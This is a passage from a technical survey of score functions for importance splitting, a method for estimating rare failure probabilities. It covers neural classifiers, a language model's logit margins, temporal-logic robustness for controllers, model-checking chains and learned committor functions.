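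For an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 200 units, the reference failure probability at ε = 0.15 was 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁶. It came from a very long run of the Hamiltonian method, one of the methods being compared, with 4,096 particles, 200 moves per round and 200 repetitions. Webb and colleagues' code gave estimates that were far too low with few kernel moves. The estimates rose steadily as the number of moves increased and matched the reference only with 500 or more. The Hamiltonian method matched it with ten or fewer.

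Tit and colleagues plot the average of the logarithms of the estimates, which is always lower than the logarithm of the average. With 1,024 particles and perfect sampling, this would lower the result by only about 7%, so it does not explain the shortfall. The agreement at 500 moves also supports the reference value, because the two methods move to higher margins in different ways.

They found the same pattern on ImageNet, with one image for each of two networks:

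| Network | Parameters | ε | Reference probability | Webb and colleagues' code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 3.4 million | 0.13 | 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹ | too low, especially with few moves |
| ResNet18 | 11 million | 0.01 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ | zero, even with many moves and particles |

The ResNet18 result is more worrying. The score was continuous, quick to compute and zero at the failure boundary, yet the method still estimated that failure was practically impossible. That output looks the same as a correct answer for a robust network. The random-move version of the paper's own method gave lower estimates on MobileNetV2 and noisier ones on ResNet18. This suggests that the kernel was the cause, though a score that gave samples an easier route to failure might also have helped.

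The finding also casts doubt on some of the 2021 certificates. Those runs used 20 to 40 random moves per replacement. They raised the level more gently than Webb and colleagues' code does, so the two cases are not directly comparable, but slow mixing would make certification more likely.

### Margins inside a language model

Text consists of discrete tokens, so a kernel cannot make an arbitrarily small change to it. Parulekar and Liu avoid this by moving the particles in the model's internal activations. Just before its output, the model holds a vector a of 512 numbers. It rescales the vector to a standard size, an operation called LayerNorm, and multiplies it by a matrix W to get one logit for each of 48,262 tokens. For a target token t, the score is

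s(u) = [LayerNorm(a)W]_t − max_{j≠t} [LayerNorm(a)W]_j, with a = uAᵀ + μ

The particle is u, a whitened version of a. Whitening subtracts the mean μ and applies a linear change of coordinates that makes the 512 numbers uncorrelated and equal in variance. Computing the score requires only the model's last step, which takes far less computation than a full evaluation.

The kernel depends on how likely each activation is, which has no known formula. Parulekar and Liu therefore collect 65,536 activations from random inputs and model the whitened coordinates as independent draws from a Student-t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, a heavy-tailed bell curve. Their run starts with 2,000 particles drawn from real activations. Each round keeps roughly the best 40% and makes 900 moves per particle. The moves follow the gradient of the fitted distribution, not of the margin, so the score still matters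 only through how it ranks activations. Estimating a probability of 10⁻⁹ takes about 23 rounds and 41 million score evaluations.

The experiments used transformers with one, two and four layers, and eight input distributions of independent random tokens. Each distribution had 256 target tokens with true probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. The reference values come from earlier work by Wu and Hilton, who ran each model on 2³² random inputs, or about 4.3 billion. A token with probability 10⁻⁹ is expected to occur only about four times in that many inputs, so its reference value has a relative standard error of 48%.

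The main competing method is Wu and Hilton's quadratic logit decomposition (QLD). It splits each of n whitened activations into a component along a direction that favours the target token and a remainder. It then adds every such component to every remainder, which gives n² artificial activations, and estimates the probability from those. QLD assumes that the two parts are independent, but whitening guarantees only that they are uncorrelated.

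Parulekar and Liu compare the methods with a loss function of their own, which stays finite when an estimate is zero. A parameter α sets how heavily it penalises underestimates. At α = 1.5, an estimate ten times too low counts about the same as one ten times too high, and at α = 2 the low one costs more. The average losses over the eight distributions were:

| Model | Splitting, α = 1.5 | QLD, α = 1.5 | Splitting, α = 2 | QLD, α = 2 |
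|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 17 | 67 | 670 | 7.9 |
| 2 layers | 51 | 54 | 20,500 | 2,017 |
| 4 layers | 28 | 47 | 4,547 | 857 |

Splitting does better when overestimates and underestimates are penalized equally, but QLD tends to overestimate, so it does better when underestimates are penalized more. The near tie for two layers comes from a single input distribution, hex. Without hex, the averages would be 19 for splitting and 52 for QLD.

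Even the best of these results is rough. At α = 1.5, an estimate that is wrong by a factor m has a loss of about 2(√m + 1/√m − 2), so the average loss of 17 corresponds to every estimate being wrong by a factor of about 110. A few tokens with very bad estimates can dominate the average, so most estimates may be much closer.

Repeating the runs did not reveal these errors. Parulekar and Liu ran the method five times on each of 264 targets. The typical standard deviation between runs on the same token was at most 0.1 in the base-10 logarithm of the estimate, a factor of 1.26. The standard deviation of the error across tokens was 0.7 to 3.1 on the same scale, or factors of 5 to about 1,300.

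They trace the deep underestimates, most visible for hex, to the tails of the fitted distribution, and report that their diagnostics do not point to poor mixing as the main cause. An effect of this size is plausible, because a coordinate of 5 or more has probability 3 × 10⁻⁷ under a normal distribution and 2 × 10⁻³ under the Student-t distribution they use. In tuning tests, the normal distribution gave a median loss about five times higher than the Student-t. The tails of real activations also depend on each other, which independent coordinates can't reproduce. Some activations that the sampler visits may not correspond to any text.

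A user could separate the two sources of error by drawing activations directly from the fitted distribution and counting how often the target token has the highest logit. For a probability of 10⁻⁶, a billion draws through the model's last step would estimate it to within about 3%. The error would come from the fitted distribution if splitting agreed with this count and both disagreed with the reference, and from the score or the kernel if splitting disagreed with the count.

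### Comparisons nobody has made

None of these four studies compared the margin with another score, so their results show that splitting on margins can work, but not that it works better than splitting on other scores. Webb and colleagues varied the number of particles, the kernel moves and the fraction kept. Tit and colleagues varied the number of particles and the certification limits in 2021, and the sampler in 2023. Parulekar and Liu varied the fitted distribution, the kernel and the loss for judging estimates.

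The clearest gap is the effect of competing classes. The margin of a misclassification is a maximum over the wrong classes, just as Breitung's misleading score is the larger of two parts. For a noisy photograph of a cat, the "dog" logit may rise quickly and then level off below the "cat" logit, while the "fox" logit rises slowly at first but accounts for most actual failures. The early levels would then discard the particles that were heading for "fox". A network with a hundred classes has 99 wrong classes that could compete in this way. A user could check for this with little extra computation by recording which wrong class has the largest logit for each particle at each level.

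The stronger remedy is to run the algorithm once per wrong class, with the target margin that Parulekar and Liu use, and add the estimates. The network gives each input only one label, so the sum counts no failure twice. This takes nine runs for MNIST and 999 for ImageNet, although many classes will contribute almost nothing to the sum.

A target margin brings a different risk, because the target has to beat every other class but the score depends only on the strongest one. An activation where the target token narrowly trails one token ranks above an activation where it trails a thousand tokens by almost twice as much, which is probably sensible. But an activation where the target trails a single hard-to-overtake token by 3 also ranks above one where it trails a thousand tokens by 3.1, even if one small change to the second activation would lift the target past all thousand at once. Parulekar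 and Liu use targets that compete with 48,261 other tokens, and they don't report how often the strongest competitor changes during a run.

Networks whose margins are nearly flat around the data are another untested case. In a network of ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input, the margin can be exactly constant over a region if all the units that lead to the logits are off. More often it will vary by a thousandth where failure requires a change of ten. Such small variation does no harm by itself, since the algorithm uses only the order of the margins. But if the small differences reflect something unrelated to failure, as in the earlier brightness example, the particles might be far from any failure by the time the margin begins to rise. Robust training tends to flatten margins by design, so Webb and colleagues' robustly trained network comes closest to this case, and direct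 sampling could not check its rarest estimates.

The missing comparison would take little compute. On Webb and colleagues' ten-class MNIST network, direct Monte Carlo with 5 × 10⁹ samples took about 20 minutes and could measure a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁸ to within about 10%. Running the same splitting code on that network with the margin, the difference of probabilities, the cross-entropy and nine separate target margins would show how much the choice of score matters when the true probability is known. The comparison would also need several kernels, because the 2023 results show that changing the kernel alone can move an estimate by orders of magnitude.

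## Measures of property violation for controllers

A controller decides how an aircraft, car or robot moves, and it fails when it breaks a requirement such as "never come within five metres of the car ahead". Before using splitting on a controller, a user has to turn the requirement into a number that measures how close the controller is to breaking it. Image classifiers don't need this step because their logits already show how close the label is to changing.

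### A single decision

The ACAS Xu networks, which Tit and colleagues certified, give an unmanned aircraft one of five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. Their inputs describe the positions, headings and speeds of that aircraft and a second one. The network computes a number for each piece of advice and selects the one with the lowest number. Researchers in formal verification have defined ten properties that the networks should have. Webb and colleagues encode each property as a function that is zero or more when an input violates it.

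Each property is a set of inequalities on the five numbers. One property compares the clear-of-conflict number with a fixed limit, and the others compare the numbers with one another. The score is the minimum of the inequalities' margins if a violation requires all of them to hold, and the maximum if any one is enough. If the network outputs 0.30 for clear of conflict, 0.12 for weak left, 0.25 for weak right, 0.15 for strong left and 0.20 for strong right, it advises weak left because that number is the lowest.

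| Requirement | Score | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Advise strong left | Maximum, over the other four, of strong left's number minus the other's | 0.03 (violation) |
| Do not advise clear of conflict | Minimum, over the other four, of the other's number minus clear of conflict's | −0.18 |
| Advise either left turn | Maximum, over the three non-left options, of the smaller left number minus the other's | −0.08 |

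The first row is the misclassification margin, with its sign adjusted because the network selects the lowest output, and the second is a target margin. Both have the same weaknesses as the original margins, though with only five outputs there are few competing classes.

Real properties also have a condition, such as "if the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left". Webb and colleagues build the condition into the input distribution, so they sample only inputs that meet it. A violation probability of 10⁻⁶ then applies only to such encounters, and a user who wants the overall risk must multiply it by how often they occur. Putting the condition into the score instead would require taking a minimum over network outputs and distances in feet, which causes the problem with units described below.

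### Distance and time to collision

One piece of bad advice rarely causes a collision, because the controller can correct it a moment later. Most tests of controllers therefore score whole trajectories. So far, the score in the driving example has been the negative of the smallest distance, which ignores speed.

Suppose car A follows 20 metres behind another car, both at 30 metres per second. Car B is 40 metres from a stationary lorry and approaches it at 20 metres per second. A is closer to a collision if we measure by distance. Time to collision is the distance divided by the speed at which the gap closes. It is 2 seconds for B but infinite for A, because A's gap isn't closing.

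Either ranking can be wrong. B needs 25 metres to stop when braking at 8 metres per second squared, so it avoids the lorry if it reacts within 0.75 seconds. If the car ahead of A brakes equally hard to a standstill, A hits it unless A reacts within 0.67 seconds. The committor would depend on the gap, both speeds, the controller's reaction time and the chance that the car ahead brakes.

Time to collision also creates a plateau, because all trajectories whose gap never closes have the same infinite value. Its reciprocal, the closing speed divided by the distance, ranks closing gaps in the same order but gives opening gaps different negative values.

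*Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha, 2019) used time to collision as its measure of danger when estimating how often OpenPilot, Comma AI's commercial driver-assistance system, would have accidents in simulated ordinary traffic. *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) replaced the hard levels with a gradually increasing penalty on the distance from failure, as Tit and colleagues later did for image classifiers. It reported smaller errors than adaptive multilevel splitting on simulated control problems, including a car-racing game. The methods it compared used the same measure of danger for each problem, so the gain came from the sampling and doesn't show which measure is best.

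Copying a trajectory partway through requires a simulator that can save its state and restart from it, which Corso and colleagues note may be difficult for some simulators. When it is, a user can instead treat the whole sequence of random disturbances as a single input and change it with a kernel. The same score works for both methods, but the second uses only its value for the complete run.

### The robustness degree

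Requirements are often more complicated than keeping a distance, and engineers write many of them in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time. Its basic statements say that some function of the signals is at least zero. It combines them with "not", "and", "or", "always" and "eventually", and the last two can apply to a limited time interval. The robustness degree ρ measures by how much a trajectory satisfies such a statement, and a few rules build it up from the parts:

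| Statement | Robustness degree |
|---|---|
| f(x) ≥ 0 at time t | f(x) at time t |
| not φ | −ρ(φ) |
| φ and ψ | the smaller of ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ) |
| φ or ψ | the larger of ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ) |
| always φ | the smallest ρ(φ) over the time interval |
| eventually φ | the largest ρ(φ) over the time interval |

A trajectory satisfies the requirement if ρ is positive and violates it if ρ is negative, with zero as the borderline. A splitting score must increase towards failure, so the score is −ρ and the threshold is zero.

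For example, let the requirement be that a car always stays at least 5 metres behind the car ahead and never drives faster than 15 metres per second. One five-second drive looks like this:

| Second | Distance (m) | Speed (m/s) | Distance − 5 | 15 − speed | Smaller margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 12 | 25 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 22 | 13 | 17 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 14 | 13.5 | 9 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 9 | 11 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
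| 4 | 12 | 9 | 7 | 6 | 6 |

"And" takes the smaller margin in each row, and "always" takes the smallest of those. This makes ρ 1.5 and the score −1.5, both determined only by the speed at second 2.

Now suppose the distance at second 3 had been 6.5 metres instead of 9. The car would have come much closer to breaking the distance limit, but the smallest margin would still be 1.5, so the score wouldn't change. If a kernel moves the disturbances, it can change everything after second 2 without raising the score, so the score doesn't guide it towards a shorter distance. If the algorithm copies trajectories instead, it copies this one only up to the moment its score first exceeded the level, which is second 2 or earlier. It then simulates the rest afresh and loses the close approach at second 3.

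The score also depends on the choice of units. If speed is measured in kilometres per hour, the speed margin at second 2 is 5.4 instead of 1.5. The smallest margin is then the 4 metres at second 3, so distance determines the score instead of speed, although the requirement is the same. In Breitung's examples, rescaling one part of a combined score likewise changes the order of the inputs.

A shared unit doesn't solve the problem. Corso and colleagues give the requirement that two aircraft must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same time. The score at each moment is the smaller of 500 − d_h and 100 − d_v, where d_h and d_v are the horizontal and vertical separations in feet. If two aircraft are 8,000 feet apart horizontally, the horizontal term is the smaller one whether they are at the same altitude or 3,000 feet apart vertically.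 The score is −7,500 in both cases, although only the aircraft at the same altitude may be seconds from a near miss.

A requirement joined by "and" can also fail in more than one way. If one drive in a hundred breaks the speed limit and one in a million breaks the distance limit, the estimate will be about one in a hundred, and almost all the final particles will be drives that break the speed limit. A user who cares about both limits needs a separate run for each.

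### Repairs

Corso and colleagues list several ways to make the robustness degree easier to optimise. The simplest is to normalise each signal, but this requires knowing its range. In the driving example, dividing the distance margin by a range of 50 metres and the speed margin by 15 metres per second gives smallest values of 0.08 for distance and 0.10 for speed, so distance determines the score. With a distance range of 30 metres, the distance value is 0.13 and speed determines the score. It may be better to scale each margin by how quickly it can change. If the aircraft close at 800 feet per second and change altitude at 25 feet per second, the first pair is about 9 seconds from a near miss and the second pair about 116 seconds.

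Dividing a margin by a positive number never changes its sign, so a normalised margin still agrees exactly with the requirement. The same is true when the terms inside a minimum or maximum are multiplied by positive weights.

Smoothing gives up that agreement in exchange for a score that responds to every term. A common smooth minimum of n margins a₁, …, a_n is

softmin(a) = −(1/k) log(e^(−k a₁) + … + e^(−k a_n))

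where k controls the sharpness. It is never above the true minimum and at most (log n)/k below it. For the ten margins in the table with k = 1, it is 0.80 instead of 1.5. If the distance at second 3 falls to 6.5 metres, it drops to 0.43, so the score now registers the close approach. With k = 10, the two values are 1.499 and 1.430, so most of the response is gone.

Smoothing can also count harmless trajectories as failures. If all ten margins are 1, no limit is broken, but the smooth minimum with k = 1 is −1.3. The smooth minimum never exceeds the true minimum, so every real violation still passes the threshold. This meets the one-sided condition of Bréhier and Lelièvre, so the estimate stays valid if the user multiplies it by the share of final trajectories that violate the original requirement.

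Other smooth minimums err in the more harmful direction, above the true minimum. One example is the average of the margins aᵢ with weights e^(−k aᵢ). With k = 1, one margin of −0.1 and nine of 0.5, this average is 0.40, so a real violation counts as safe and the estimate omits it. Requirements that mix "and" with "or" also need smooth maximums. The usual smooth maximum is too high by up to (log n)/k, so the combined score can be too high or too low, and the threshold has to move by the largest possible error.

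The smooth minimum also makes the score rise as the trajectory gets longer, even when nothing happens, because each time step adds a term to the sum. A thousand identical steps score 6.9/k higher than one step. This can be useful if longer exposure means more risk, but the size of the rise depends on k, not on the actual danger.

Some fixes designed for falsification, the search for any single violation, don't carry over to splitting. Corso and colleagues describe a method that optimises −e^(−ρ) instead of ρ, but this is an increasing function of ρ, so it doesn't change an adaptive splitting run. Another method measures the robustness of each signal separately and chooses the signal for each search step with a bandit algorithm, which learns from past results which option to try next. Changing the score between rounds of splitting would make the product formula invalid, because the formula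 requires the levels to be nested events. The nearest equivalent is a separate splitting run for each signal.

Corso and colleagues also describe cost functions that reward likely disturbances, to find the most probable failure. Splitting already draws disturbances in proportion to their probability, so adding this reward to the score would count probability twice. It could also push the score of a very likely but harmless trajectory past the failure threshold.

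Improvements measured in falsification are weak evidence for splitting, as with adversarial attacks, because the search needs to find only one failure.

### Scores built from a logical property

Statistical model checking simulates a probabilistic model many times to estimate how often it has some property. Jegourel, Legay and Sedwards (2013), in *Importance Splitting for Statistical Model Checking Rare Properties*, build a score for splitting out of the property itself. They look for a chain of properties in which each implies the one before it and the last is the rare event. The simplest score is the number of properties in the chain that a path satisfies. They describe several ways to find a chain:

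- If the property is a list of conditions joined by "and", add them one at a time. The order is free, so a user can choose one that makes the steps about equally hard.
- If the property says that a quantity reaches some value, use smaller values as levels.
- If the property says that something stays true for t seconds, use shorter times as levels.

The last method suits failures in which a required event doesn't happen in time, such as a car not reaching its goal within 100 seconds. The score is the time that has passed without success. *Distributed Verification of Rare Properties using Importance Splitting Observers* (Jegourel, Legay and colleagues, 2015) uses this score for a group of computers that need to elect a leader, where the rare event is that no leader emerges in 420 steps.

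Properties of the form "this happens within t seconds" are harder to score. Allowing more time makes the property easier to satisfy, but a path that has used up its t seconds without success would get a higher score just when success has become impossible.

The 2015 paper also states that, ideally, one partial path should score higher than another if and only if it has a higher chance of eventually satisfying the property. The committor gives this order.

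A chain of properties often has few links, and that is costly. If all states on a level have the same chance of going on, the squared relative standard error of the estimate with N simulations per level is

[1 + (1 − p₁)/(N p₁)] × … × [1 + (1 − p_m)/(N p_m)] − 1

where p₁, …, p_m are the conditional probabilities of the m levels. For a probability of 10⁻⁶ and N = 1,000, equally hard levels give:

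| Levels | Probability of each step | Relative standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ | 32 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 0.063 | 0.28 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| No limit | close to 1 | 0.12 |

The first few levels matter most. Going from 20 levels to an unlimited number gains very little and requires more simulated runs.

Jegourel and colleagues tested chains on three models in 2013, with 1,000 simulations per level. In the first, a chemical network, molecules of type C turn into type D and then into type E. The rare event is having more than 460 molecules of D, and the levels are lower counts of D. In the second, 100 philosophers around a table share chopsticks, and the rare event is that a particular one finishes eating within seven steps. The levels are the stages of a meal, from reaching for a chopstick to putting both down. In the third, 12 components of three types fail and a repair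 service fixes them. The rare event is that all 12 are broken at once, and the score is the number of broken components.

They report the conditional probability of every level, so the formula gives the error that a perfect score would have had with the same levels:

| Model | Levels | Estimated probability | Error with a perfect score | Measured error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical network | 8 | 8.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 35% | 160% |
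| Philosophers | 5 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 68% | 115% |
| Repair | 11 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 30% | 69% |

The measured errors are roughly two to five times as large, most likely because states with the same score can have very different chances of reaching the rare event. Counting D molecules ignores how many C molecules remain to replenish them. A philosopher who picks up a chopstick at step two has more time to finish than one who does so at step five. In the repair model, the service fixes all broken components of types 1 and 2 in a group but those of type 3 one by one, so it matters which components are broken. Garvels and colleagues found the same kind of problem with two queues, where the natural score ignored the customers waiting in the first.

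Of the three models, only the repair model has a known answer, 1.177 × 10⁻⁷. The average over 100 runs was 14% too high. An error of 69% per run gives that average a standard error of about 7%, so the gap is about two standard errors. Chance would produce a gap that large about one time in 20.

*An Effective Heuristic for Adaptive Importance Splitting in Statistical Model Checking* (2014), by the same three researchers, addresses the shortage of levels by using a rule of thumb to add finer values between the logical levels. For the dining philosophers, the rule favours short paths because they have more time left. The 2015 paper applies the rule to a version with 150 philosophers and a probability of about 10⁻⁶. Its adaptive runs used 109 levels and had a standard deviation of 2.1 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ for fixed-level runs with only the five logical levels.

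However, the finer runs took 5.4 seconds instead of 1.7, so for the same computing time their variance is only about 1.8 times smaller. In another test, with ten counters that influence each other, the adaptive runs used 3,942 levels and the fixed-level runs used four, and the gain for equal time was about 1.4. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the score, because the algorithms differ too. Jegourel and colleagues conclude that several simple runs in parallel can match a finely tuned one in less time, so scores don't need to be highly optimised.

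Even when there are few levels, their placement matters. With the counters, the score ran from 0 to 99, and equally spaced levels produced no successes until the last two were about five points apart. After some trial and error, the levels were set at 80, 90, 95 and 99.

Turning a logical property into a score isn't fully automatic either. *Rare Events for Statistical Model Checking* (Legay, Sedwards and Traonouez, 2016) describes software that translates a property into an observer, a small program that follows the simulation and decides whether the property holds, but the user has to edit the observer to produce an adequate score.

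Splitting must also copy the observer's memory with each trajectory. For example, to decide whether a car has been stable for 100 steps at some point in a drive, an observer has to store recent history, and a copied trajectory without that history would be evaluated incorrectly. Jegourel and colleagues restrict their logic so that this memory doesn't grow with the time limits in the property. The running minimums and maximums used to compute the robustness degree are also part of the state, so splitting must copy them too.

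### Scores composed automatically

Engineers who describe a system as a set of interacting components can get a score without designing one. *Better Automated Importance Splitting for Transient Rare Events* (Budde, D'Argenio and Hartmanns, 2017) builds the score starting from a logical formula for the rare event.

1. They assign each basic condition in the formula to the component it refers to.
2. For each component, they search backwards from the states that meet the condition and record how many transitions every other state is away from them.
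3. They replace each "and" and "or" in the formula by a plus sign and each condition by its distance.

A smaller total distance means the system is nearer to the rare event. *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) describes the usual last step, subtracting the distance from its largest possible value so that the score rises as the system nears the event.

Suppose the rare event is that a queue holds five customers and a pump is broken. With three customers and a working pump, the queue is two transitions from meeting its condition and the pump is one, so the sum is 3. Unlike the minimum in the robustness degree, the sum changes whenever either distance does. The sum works less well for "or". If the event is "A or B", a state that already meets A but is seven transitions from B has a sum of 7, while a state that is two transitions from each has a sum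 of 4. The sum therefore ranks the second state as closer to the event, even though the event has already happened in the first.

Counting transitions also leaves out their probabilities. A state one transition from failure ranks above a state three transitions away, even if the one transition has probability 10⁻⁶ and each of the three has probability 0.1. Budde and colleagues accept this limitation and promise no improvement in any particular case. They aim for scores that are usually good and don't require an expert.

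The experiments tested the method on six models: three queueing systems, two communication protocols and a file server. Each run continued until the 95% confidence interval was within 10% of the estimate, or until a time limit of 10 or 20 minutes. Direct Monte Carlo reached the time limit in most cases. The preferred algorithm, RESTART, starts new copies whenever a trajectory rises a level and ends a copy when it falls below the level where it began. RESTART with automatically chosen levels and numbers of copies usually performed best. The method handled probabilities down to about 10⁻²³.

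The exception was a model of two wireless stations, where the rare event is that both have backed off the maximum number of times. Here they used the larger of the two distances instead of the sum. No version of RESTART finished in 20 minutes, but all the other splitting algorithms did. The experiments show how much the algorithm matters when the score comes from a fixed recipe, but they don't compare the recipe with scores designed by experts.

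*Rare Event Simulation for non-Markovian repairable Fault Trees* (2019) extends the method by deriving a score from a fault tree, a diagram that shows which combinations of component failures cause the whole system to fail. The score combines one function for each part of the tree.

*Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (Dengler, Budde and colleagues, 2025) covers systems in which the rare event depends on timing. In some fault trees, the system fails only if two parts fail in a given order. The simulation draws the failure times in advance, so the order may already be settled while both parts still work. A score that records only which parts work gives the same value to a state that can still lead to failure and to one that can't. Dengler and colleagues therefore include upper and lower bounds on the timers in the backward search, which means it has to handle more states. They have tested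 a prototype on a single example from reliability engineering.

These searches need a finite list of states for each component. Such a list exists for a traffic light or a sensor that either works or doesn't, but not for the positions and speeds in a driving simulation or the internal activations of a neural controller. For a learned controller, the recipe could provide the part of the score for the discrete surroundings, such as which sensors have failed, and distances and robustness degrees could provide the rest.

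### Limits of simulation evidence

Even an exact estimate gives the failure probability only under the assumed model of disturbances, which Corso and colleagues say comes from expert knowledge or data. In the driving example, nearly all collisions come from the one drive in 100,000 in which the pedestrian is already in the road. If real pedestrians are there in one drive in 10,000, the true collision probability is about ten times the estimate. The splitting run's standard error doesn't include this modeling error, and using more particles doesn't reduce it.

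A camera-based controller also depends on the simulator for the images its network receives. If it fails on an effect the simulator doesn't draw, such as glare on a wet road, that failure has probability zero in the simulation, whichever score function is used.

The result also covers only the requirement as written. For example, a car that never leaves its parking space satisfies the distance and speed limits in every simulation. Corso and colleagues distinguish verification, which checks that a system meets its stated requirements, from validation, which checks that it does what people want.

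Finding no failures is weaker evidence of safety with score-guided splitting than with direct simulation. If ten million direct simulations contain no collision, the collision probability under the model is below 3 × 10⁻⁷ with 95% confidence, for any controller. A splitting run that ends with an estimate near zero gives no such bound, because the score may have steered the particles away from the failures.

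Webb and colleagues add that probability is the wrong measure if someone is trying to cause the failure. A hostile pilot can fly the approach that makes a collision-avoidance network give bad advice, even if that approach would almost never occur in ordinary traffic. The relevant measure is then the distance to the nearest failing input. Splitting may not find that input, because the failing inputs can have a probability below the floor at which the run stops, or exactly zero.

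## Scores learned from simulation data

Every score described so far comes from a network's outputs, a written requirement or someone's understanding of the system. Hartmann, Jöster and colleagues (2026), in *Importance sampling with unbounded random stopping times*, call the need for such prior knowledge a disadvantage of splitting. For trajectory problems the best score is the committor, which researchers in physics and chemistry approximate by fitting functions to simulated trajectories. Some researchers who test learned agents do something similar.

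### The one-step equation

To fail from state x, a process must first move to some next state y and then fail from there. The committor therefore satisfies

q(x) = Σ_y P(x → y) q(y)

for every x outside the safe set A and the failure set B, where P(x → y) is the probability that y comes next. Suppose that a car's next second leads to a state with committor 0.2 with probability 0.01, and otherwise to a state with committor 0.001. Its committor now is 0.01 × 0.2 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 0.003. Any constant function also satisfies the equation, so a fit needs the boundary values as well: q = 0 on A and q = 1 on B. Together they determine q, as long as every trajectory eventually ends in A or B.

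A user then chooses a flexible function f, usually a neural network, and adjusts it to minimise a loss. *Approximating committor functions* (Pigeon, Stoltz and Lelièvre, 2026) reviews the main choices. The simplest loss is the average of [f(x) − Y]² over trajectories started from many points x, where Y is 1 if the trajectory fails and 0 if it doesn't. The expected loss at x is q(1 − q) + (f − q)², where q is the committor, the probability that a trajectory from x fails. This is smallest when f equals q. But measuring a small committor to within 10% this way takes about 100/q trajectories from x.

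Another loss penalises violations of the one-step equation by squaring the difference between f(x) and the average of f over the next states. It needs only short simulations, and the starting points can come from any distribution that covers the relevant states. However, estimating the average from a single next state per starting point generally gives the wrong function, because minimising the squared differences then favours flat functions. For example, if x leads to A or B with equal probability, its committor is 0.5, and the squared difference is 0.25 even when f is exactly right. The usual remedy is to simulate two independent next steps from each starting point and multiply the two differences, since the average of that product is the square of the average difference.

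Physicists can often avoid the second simulation. If a system is time-reversible, meaning that a recording of it in equilibrium is equally likely played backwards, then minimising the single-step squared difference on equilibrium data does give the committor. Driving and text generation aren't time-reversible, so this shortcut doesn't apply to them.

Squared losses also barely penalize errors where the committor is small. Setting f to zero where q is 10⁻³ adds only 10⁻⁶ to the loss, but splitting needs a score that distinguishes such a state from one with a committor of 10⁻⁶, which is a thousand times less likely to lead to failure. Pigeon and colleagues cite earlier work in which fitting the logarithm of the committor gave better results.

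### Data without failures

None of these losses works if the data contain no failures. With a failure probability of 10⁻⁶, a batch of 100,000 ordinary simulations has no failures about nine times in ten. Every outcome Y is then 0, so the learned score is the constant f = 0, which fits perfectly. This score also satisfies the one-step equation at every recorded step, because the boundary value of 1 never appears in the data.

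The way round this is to let splitting produce the data:

1. Start from a rough score, either designed by hand or fitted to whatever data exist.
2. Run splitting with it.
3. Fit a new function to the resulting trajectories.
4. Use that function as the score and repeat from step 2 until it stops changing.

Step 3 has to include the discarded trajectories, with appropriate weights. The surviving trajectories were kept because they later reached high scores, so using only their data would make early states look more dangerous than they are.

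Physicists use the same cycle with other sampling methods. *Deep Learning Method for Computing Committor Functions with Adaptive Sampling* (Lin and Ren, 2024) proposes two schemes for choosing where to sample when fitting a neural network to the committor. *Ceci n'est pas un committor, yet it samples like one* (2026) alternates between refitting an approximate committor to all the data so far and simulating with artificial biases computed from that committor, until the result converges.

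The cycle can also reinforce a mistake. In the earlier example with two routes, a first batch of 1,000 trajectories contains about one visit to B, the rare state behind nearly all the failures, and that visit almost certainly doesn't lead to failure. The batch therefore contains no evidence for ranking B above A, the common state that hardly ever leads to failure. Later rounds copy trajectories in A and add more data about it. Seeing one failure through B takes about a million ordinary simulations, but only about a thousand if the simulator can start in B. A user who suspects such a state can add short simulations from it to the training data, because a one-step fit doesn't require natural starting points.

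### Learning from nearest analogues

Lucente, Rolland and colleagues (2021), in *Coupling rare event algorithms with data-based learned committor functions*, fit the committor from the recorded states of one long simulation, without a neural network. For each recorded state, they find the 150 closest recorded states, called its analogues. They treat the states that directly followed those analogues as its possible next states, each with probability 1/150. The one-step equation then becomes a finite set of linear equations that can be solved without further sampling.

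The score of a state that isn't in the recording is the average of the fitted values of its ten nearest recorded states, with closer states weighted more heavily. Equal weights would give the same score to every state with the same ten neighbours, creating plateaus.

Their first test used the two-channel landscape of Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues, with enough noise that the particle crosses between the deep valleys about once every hundred time units. The recording contained 21 crossings. To compare the learned score with two hand-made ones, they divided the standard deviation of each score's splitting estimate by the ideal value from the variance formula. The exact committor would give a ratio of 1.

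| Score | Standard deviation relative to the ideal |
|---|---|
| Horizontal position | 1.40 |
| Weighted distance from the starting valley | 1.25 |
| Learned from 21 crossings | 1.12 |

To match the learned score's precision, the horizontal score would need about 1.6 times as many trajectories and the distance score about 1.25 times as many. These gains are modest, and each evaluation of the learned score requires a search for neighbours. The larger benefit was a more accurate average estimate. Over thousands of runs, the learned score's average agreed with direct simulation once each run had at least 250 trajectories, while the horizontal score's average was too low and the distance score's was too high. Lucente and colleagues attribute both errors to apparent bias, although that effect usually makes estimates too low.

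Smaller recordings gave erratic scores. With two crossings, the ratio averaged about 1.6. Learned scores could be better or worse than the hand-made ones with six or fewer crossings, but were consistently better with eight or more. The fitted committor began to resemble the true one only when the data included a crossing through each of the two channels, so one crossing was not enough.

The second test used the Charney–DeVore model, a simplified atmosphere with six variables that switches between a steady eastward jet and a meandering flow. With 38 switches in the recording, the ratio was about 1.2. The learned score and a simple linear score both gave the right probability, but only the learned score gave the right average duration of a switch.

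Lucente and colleagues ran the cycle only once, starting from a recording that already contained the rare event many times. Their results show that a few dozen examples can be enough to learn a good score for these systems, but they don't cover cases where ordinary simulation produces no examples.

### Learning from the start and end states alone

Pigeon and colleagues tackle that case, with a new loss. They study a particle that rolls downhill on an energy landscape while receiving small random pushes, and β sets how weak the pushes are. Along any such path, before it reaches A or B, Itô's formula from stochastic calculus gives

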